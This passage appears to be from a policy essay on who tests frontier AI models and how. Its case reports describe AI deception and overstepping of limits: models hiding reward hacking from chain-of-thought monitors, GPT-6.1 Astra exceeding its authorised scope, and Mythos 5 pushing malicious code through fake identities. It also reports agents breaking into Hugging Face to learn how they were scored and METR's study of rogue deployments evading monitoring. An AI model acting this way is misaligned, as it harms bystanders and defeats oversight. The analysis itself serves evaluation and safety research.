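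If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it would have taken 126 by the end. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked the model's honesty by searching its reasoning for incriminating words would have recorded a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

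In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and did not produce a production model, so the same mistake might have a larger or smaller effect on a frontier model. OpenAI had already tested for the effect deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for thinking about cheating, and it learned to cheat while hiding its intent.

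An outside evaluator with the finished model and its complete reasoning would have had trouble discovering this, because the evidence came from two points in training, a record of what the penalty applied to, and a second run for comparison. Academics can and should do similar experiments on open models, but they need the developer to tell them whether the accident happened to a particular commercial model. A short statement of whether any part of training put pressure on the written reasoning would help every evaluator who relies on that reasoning, and would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

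Access to training also doesn't help with questions nobody has thought to ask. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any other current model. People learned this only after Google released the model, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned, a few hours after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI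 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. The Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), describes the decision as a delay and gives the model's increased persistence in completing its tasks as a likely reason for the problem.

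This case shows how effective decision-oriented testing can be, since the tests found a problem and the company gave up a launch because of it. That is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides test results. The tests probably didn't need the deepest access, because black-box evaluators can compare an agent's actions with its instructions and its report. An outside group with a few weeks could have repeated both evaluations, but it couldn't have stopped the release.

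OpenAI's public explanation leaves the standard unclear. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one is easy to apply, but it is adequate only if the last one was safe enough. If the predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, the baseline had already done worse than older models in AISI's simulations. Matching it would not show that GPT-6.1 Astra stays within its limits often enough to be trusted with someone's files and accounts.

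Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but didn't want such decisions to depend on a company's voluntary process. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence from other tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, and that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do in groups.

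The people who judge the results also work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This arrangement can produce a cautious decision, as it may have done here, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company was cautious or had an unusually bad model.

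### Choosing the best of many results

The companies that build and sell AI also design and promote many of the tests for it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the same evaluations serve as marketing, governance tools, and evidence for or against regulation. A company that relies on a test for all three has a reason to publish only favorable results, even if every number it publishes is correct.

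Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The paper analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

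A company can gain from this by chance alone. If it submits 27 equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. To check how large the variation was, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. The ratings of two different versions of a larger model differed by 38 points.

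They also found that most of the site's data went to a few companies. Google received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

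The Arena's operators replied that any provider could test models privately, that the paper undercounted open models, and that ArenaHard doesn't use human votes. They also argued that a released model keeps collecting votes, which gradually correct a lucky rating. That is a good answer to the problem of chance, but it doesn't help when the versions really differ and the company picks the one that best suits the voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which took second place, while the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd.

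Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too. But the duplicate test is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and the leaderboard's operators didn't deny that companies had tested privately.

On a danger test, by contrast, a developer that wants to release a model would prefer a low score. It could get one by testing several checkpoints, prompts or token limits and reporting the least alarming combination. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that outsiders could not detect this from the published score, though it is not evidence that anyone has done it in a safety evaluation. To detect it, outsiders would need to know how many versions the company tested and which test it had chosen in advance as the one that counts.

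Companies rarely commit to anything that firm in their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers testing.

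The policies were especially weak on independent checks inside the company. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

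Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, and a developer may do more than its policy promises. OpenAI's two-week pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are possible examples. Developers also have a legal reason to be vague, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. A company that promised outsiders the chance to repeat every important test would take a legal risk that competitors with vaguer frameworks avoid.

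### Testing by a rival

Another developer can do the testing, which reduces the conflict of interest without losing the expertise. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

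Each company reported useful findings about the other's models, covering strengths as well as weaknesses. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with serious misuse, including developing biological weapons, much more readily than Claude or o3 did. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. Anthropic also judged o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, and OpenAI found that Claude did well at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the system's rules.

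A rival developer has no stake in another company's model looking good, and it has the staff and computing power to test the model properly. It can also run tests that the other company didn't design and hasn't trained against.

But the exercise covered models already on sale, so it couldn't inform the decision to release them. The two companies didn't exchange training data or a series of checkpoints, which would have meant giving trade secrets to a direct competitor, so neither could have discovered an accident like Google's. Each also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which may have encouraged fairness or just politeness. And both companies benefit if the public thinks developers can police one another, so neither is well placed to question methods they share.

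The arrangement also depends on relations between the companies. Shortly before the two companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said that access for safety evaluations would continue. Government institutes and independent evaluators can also lose access, but they don't compete with the developer for customers.

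### The research developers publish

Developers publish some very good foundational research on evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), from Anthropic, shows how to calculate the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Treating those questions as independent can make the standard error less than a third of what it should be, so a difference between two models may look real when it is due to chance.

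In 2024, OpenAI repaired a widely used coding benchmark, SWE-bench. It paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, and they rejected about 68%, mostly because the task description was too vague or the scoring marked correct solutions wrong. OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o, solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the new version, SWE-bench Verified, about double its 16% on the original. The repair was valuable for safety because OpenAI used the benchmark to track how well models could work on their own, and the old version underestimated them.

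That overlap of interests helps explain what developers publish. They gain from better statistics, from removing faults that make their models look weak, and from methods that their own release teams can use. Even Google's finding about written reasoning was fairly safe to publish. It came from a small run that produced no product, and it supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

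Developers have less reason to study whether their past safety decisions were right. Suppose pre-release tests put the rate of a dangerous behaviour at 1 in 10,000 tasks, and usage records later showed 1 in 1,000. The comparison would be some of the best evidence on whether such tests predict how models behave in use, and researchers could use it to learn which kinds of test fail most often. It would also show that the company had released a model based on a wrong estimate, which lawyers and regulators would notice.

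The same goes for having a second team repeat an important evaluation without seeing the first team's result, or for publishing every test that a company tried and dropped. The work is tedious, takes staff away from the next release and can only embarrass the company that pays for it. Others could do much of it if they had the records. To compare tests with later use, they would need the original test design, the exact version of the model and a properly anonymised sample of what happened after release. At present only the developer has all three.

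## What do government institutes add?

A government institute may be able to get records that developers keep from other outsiders, because it has no product to sell and may have the legal power to demand them. Few institutes have that power. Britain's AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it can't make a company hand over anything. The EU's AI Office can, but it has had that power only since August 2026.

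### What a public body can bring

To test whether a model could help someone shut down a power grid, evaluators first have to work out how an attacker would do it and where most attackers get stuck. In an early account of its methods, AISI wrote that this work often needs highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. Institute staff with security clearances can get such information from the intelligence services and build a test around the hardest step. University researchers mostly rely on public sources, so they may test an easy step instead of the hardest one.

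But secrecy makes it harder to check whether a test is valid. SWE-bench is public, and OpenAI still had to pay dozens of reviewers to find its faults. If a classified test rejects correct answers or omits a common kind of attack, only people with clearance can find out, and they may all work for the agency that wrote it.

An institute can also give the same task to several companies' models with the filters off. A developer can normally do this only with its own models, unless a rival agrees to an exchange like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Such comparisons help show whether a worrying behaviour is specific to one model.

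Politicians can demand answers from a public body. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer to Parliament. In the United States, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the government's testing centre had stopped publishing its reports. But the same chain of authority lets a government tell its institute what to test and what to keep secret.

Most institutes lack legal power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. AISI doesn't appear to want that to change soon. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and says it does not wish to impose requirements.

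### The EU's legal powers

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can test a general-purpose model when the company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying with the law. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

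If the results raise serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

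The Act does not make companies wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model, so these powers are better suited to investigations than to routine release testing. Companies whose models pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the Office, and the Office can ask for records of their internal tests. Its staff could use both to compare what a company predicted with what went wrong later, a kind of research that developers have little reason to publish.

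That comparison would still be limited, because reported incidents are a small and unrepresentative share of a model's use. The Office would also have to show that it needed the records to assess compliance, and it would need staff who can design tests. In the July 2025 joint exercise, others designed the tests for it.

### How AISI tests and what it publishes

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its early work covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, models that act on their own, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as manipulation.

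AISI described a staged plan that starts with quick automated tests. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation and new attacks. A large jump in capability leads to full expert testing, which can include "uplift" studies, where some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use only existing tools, such as internet search. Comparing the two groups shows how much the model adds, which a benchmark score can't show directly.

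The weakness of testing in stages is that if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody starts the slower tests that might have found it. AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how well one stage could substitute for the next. To find out, its staff would have to run the slower tests on models that had passed the quick ones, which is hard to justify with a release date approaching. AISI also considered the science too undeveloped for an independent test to certify a model as safe.

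Developers have sometimes given AISI less time than it expected to need for even the first stage of its plan. For example, it had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. AISI presented the plan as an ideal to work towards, and its staff may have become faster since they wrote it, but three days is still too short for an uplift study.

Pre-release testing still finds problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way, citing its parent department's annual report. Finding a flaw is useful even if the test was too short to rule out others, because the developer can fix it before release.

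AISI also publishes tools and research on methods. Its Inspect software for building and running evaluations is open source. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces a best-practice guide from the international network and mentions AISI's new Engineering Playbook. Researchers elsewhere can therefore reuse much of AISI's technical work even if they can't access the same models.

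Some of AISI's research comes directly from early access to models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for testing alignment and applies them to four models, including a pre-release version of Claude. AISI's work on token limits and cheating came out of its cyber evaluations. In these cases, AISI learned about both current models and testing itself from the same tests.

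Other projects aren't tied to a particular launch. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models. It found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Another study published the same day tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. Academics could do much of this work too, because it doesn't require access to commercial models before release.

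### The American framework

The American centre started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name probably follows from President Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence", reported on September 30 in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but Trump gave much of the power over frontier testing to national security officials.

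On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order that created the testing framework. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials build a classified set of cyber tests, and a model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model.

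Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full period would just meet the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most testing. But the government may take less than the 30-day maximum.

The framework is formally voluntary, but a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the administration may not feel free to refuse a test. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

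The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. An official confirmed that the administration had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the administration did not release the document or the test metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

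It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and some questions might help attackers. These reasons don't obviously apply to the start date or the procedure for disputing a result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to fall below the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the evaluations. Many of their staff already work with secret material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

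This is a practical way to catch errors without publishing the tests. The checkers would be independent of the developers but would still depend on the Defense Department for funding. The Federation also doesn't show how much of the 30 days the extra step would take.

### Who gets to test first?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all went on sale on September 22. If AISI didn't have these models by then, it missed the chance to test them before release.

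American officials gave two reasons. One official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second reason, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Neither company responded to Reuters or ITPro, so their reasons for complying, if they did, are not public.

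The security argument makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because a government would want time to repair its own systems. But AISI is an established testing partner that works with British security agencies, and the White House didn't explain how sharing a model with it would endanger American systems. The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless the American review of that model had already finished.

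Testing one after the other also wastes time. If American officials use most of a 30-day window and the company releases the model soon afterwards, AISI gets only the last few days. Testing at the same time lets each institute check whether it gets the same results as the other with different tasks and staff, and lets the developer respond to both sets of findings before release.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report gives no official reason for the change, and neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off, so it evidently regained at least OpenAI's cooperation. Still, the episode showed that AISI can lose access because of a foreign government's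 request, even if it has good relations with the companies.

### CAISSI and the White House

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also gained influence over the American testing centre. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

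In November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

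Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree that control was moving towards the White House. Neither shows that anyone changed a test result. The centre had stopped publishing by August, so the autumn reorganisation can't be the reason it stopped, although the White House's earlier role in managing the centre might be. Congress asked for an explanation, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

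CAISSI's closeness to the White House helps with urgent decisions. If it finds that a model can break into important government systems, the people who can order repairs should know that day. But those same officials might want a favourable result for an American company, or an unfavourable one for a company they are in dispute with. To guard against this, CAISSI could record its methods and thresholds before testing and send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time, even when the tests are secret.

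Frequent changes of director make it harder for the centre to resist pressure. The administration hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI had a serious failure in its own testing despite its independence from the companies. In late July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with one it already used. This was closer to foundational evaluation research than to a release decision, because AISI was also trying out a test.

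AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people or organisations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

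Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. The gap suggests that the models differ, but it's hard to say by how much because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and used, and AISI found that the 19 actions belonged to a few connected lines of behaviour. The incident proves that Mythos 5 could act this way, but 21% is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere.

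AISI's choices made the incident possible. Staff had given the agents internet access to download tools and had turned off the companies' cyber classifiers, both of which were common in this kind of testing. They hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules. But the behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions, so the fault doesn't fully explain it.

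The actions began on July 25, and AISI discovered them on July 28, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. But nobody had been monitoring the agents with a system designed to stop them, and AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reviewed its test design, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that these changes allowed most evaluation work to resume. Several important models came out during the roughly two-month pause, so a mistake in a research exercise also reduced the institute's capacity to test new releases.

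#### Did the model think the people were real?

AISI's alignment researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially clear in Mythos 5.

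In one version, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. AISI (2026) reported that this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. This is good evidence that the model hadn't simply misunderstood whether the person was real. It isn't conclusive, because the people in these later experiments were simulated, and the model may have had other clues that they were.

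Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it's in a simulation. This is the right default for a release decision. A model that attacks whenever it concludes that nobody is real would be dangerous in ordinary use, especially if it reaches that conclusion for bad reasons. A developer that dismissed every such case as a mistake about the test would learn very little from testing.

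Anthropic responded to AISI's findings the same day with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirmed the nine runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company also pointed out that AISI had enabled internet access and that the model lacked the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on generally released models. Those conditions help explain how the model could attack real people, but they don't excuse its decision to deceive them.

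Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One test would be to suppress the model's internal signs that it's being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and run the scenario again. Anthropic can do this at any time, but AISI would need white-box access.

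#### What a public tester owes the public

The people the agents approached had never agreed to take part in a test, so a public institute has to build an environment that prevents harm even if the model behaves as badly as possible. It also has to be as open about its own failures as it expects companies to be about theirs. AISI did this well by publishing a detailed account within a week and contacting those affected. Its plan for an outside review by METR was important because AISI had otherwise investigated itself.

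Stricter containment can make a test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. The simulated environment that AISI used for GPT-6 Astra protected real people, but a model may more easily recognise that such an environment is artificial. AISI already tests many companies' models in simulated environments, so it could help other evaluators by measuring how much each restriction changes the results.

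### Can an institute do both jobs?

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News. That implies about $80 million for AISI. Twenty undisclosed software flaws might cost $1 million to $2 million, which is 10% to 20% of CAISI's annual budget but less than 3% of AISI's.

Computing is less of an obstacle, since either institute could afford a few thousand long cyber runs for an important question. Skilled staff are probably harder to find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has brought leading technical experts into government despite paying less than private companies. After the July incident, though, several teams had to take time from other projects to work on security.

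AISI can also pay outsiders to do research. It selected 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, and announced in February 2026 that total funding, including money from partners, had reached £27 million. These grants are for alignment, which overlaps only partly with research on whether tests are valid. A similar programme for evaluation research would let academics take on questions that AISI's staff keep postponing.

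The British institute can reasonably do both kinds of work. It does best when a release test raises a wider question, as happened with token limits and cheating, because its staff already have the models and the results. It's less well placed to study whether a company's past safety decisions were right, because it would need the company's records and might not be invited back if it published an embarrassing answer.

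CAISI should concentrate on a few pre-release tests that need classified knowledge. It has too little money for a large research programme, and it doesn't publish, so other evaluators can't learn from its methods or find its mistakes. A larger budget would help it do more research, but whether it publishes is a political choice.

Demand is also growing for testing before a model is finished. AISI warned in October that risks now emerge during development. If institutes try to test throughout development with the same staff, they'll have even less time to research whether their tests work.

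## Can independent evaluators take over testing before release?

Independent evaluators usually get a model when its developer has almost finished it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cyber evaluation. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

METR published its investigation of the incident in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Locking up the answers would not stop agents that are looking for the scoring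 rules.

An outside body can establish how many agents took part in an incident, how they coordinated and what their goals probably were. It's much harder to estimate how often the same thing would happen again, because agents can influence one another, as they did in AISI's incident.

Apollo is right about the timing, but testers who know what to look for can find the same tendency in a finished model, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.6 Sol in a test with planted targets. An outside evaluator working inside the company might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and did not prevent it. Apollo also had a stake in its conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

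Its better argument is that some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Evaluators who only query a model can't learn whether the company's monitors cover everywhere its agents run, or how staff respond to alarms.

### What outsiders could examine during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how outsiders could examine the later stages of training, mainly to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it never did anything visibly wrong while people could catch it, and if its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict how it would act in other situations.

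Both conditions might hold for the finished model but not for earlier versions. A model might reason openly about gaming its training at one checkpoint and show no sign of this at the next, either because the tendency disappeared or because the model stopped writing it down. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

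The simplest approach is to test intermediate checkpoints. A developer can run the evaluator's tests itself and return the transcripts, and Apollo thinks developers should start doing this right away. But an evaluator who finds something strange in a transcript has to ask the developer for another round of tests, while an evaluator with direct access can change the test and try again.

Evaluators would learn more with access to the training data. If a model learned to game its training, the cause might be one bad set of examples, which the developer can remove, or a general pressure across hundreds of training tasks, which is much harder to fix. Apollo worries that developers' staff will have strong incentives to settle on the easy explanation, and wants outsiders to check.

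Outsiders could also review the decisions staff made during training. Staff who see worrying reasoning partway through a run may add examples of nicer-looking reasoning and continue. Each fix may be sensible, but enough of them will in effect select for reasoning that looks good to staff. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect. A log of what staff saw and how they responded would show how often they had made such fixes, although Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is too much.

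Developers can protect bulk data, such as millions of transcripts, by keeping it on their own machines and limiting how much leaves. But an evaluator can remember an idea that fits in two sentences, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it.

These assessments can run during training, so they don't have to delay a release the way testing a final model usually does. That removes one of the developers' main practical objections. But evaluators have no confirmed case of scheming from a real training run to try their methods on. Apollo suggests developing the methods on old runs, whose secrets are worth less to competitors. A developer could also plant a known fault in an old run and see whether the evaluators find it without help.

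### METR's month with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first attempt at this kind of work across several companies. From February 16 to March 16, METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full chains of thought, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

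METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Some of the evidence came from a separate exercise at Anthropic. According to Wiblin, a red-teamer (someone who plays the attacker) spent three weeks inside the company, imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. Only an insider could do this well, because a good plan depends on details such as which logs people actually read.

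METR made significant concessions to get the companies to take part. Any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

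These concessions most weaken METR's reassuring judgement that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment robust, which depended partly on what the companies told it about their own defences. Its finding that agents could start a small rogue deployment is fairly convincing, because METR needed the companies' cooperation and so had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

The pilot wasn't tied to any model's release, and METR had no power to delay a release. It was closer to a periodic inspection of the companies than to testing before release.

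### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other developers did. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

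More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. They also wanted several organisations to cover different risks, and evaluators to have editorial control and protection from retaliation. OpenAI set out its own terms four days later. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company named four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

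Gyges (2026) replied sharply to the comparison with banks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answering the title's question with "No." Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees.

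The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. The social ties are a reason for caution, though they did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic two months later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI signed

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders will examine the confidential evidence and share their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

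METR sent six people to Anthropic, which gave them equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This comes close to what Amodei promised.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, the point at which the company should start to worry about AI speeding up its own development. An outsider with only Anthropic's public report would have found it hard to challenge the company's judgement. However, the review came out 16 weeks after July 15, too late to affect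 how the models were used at the time.

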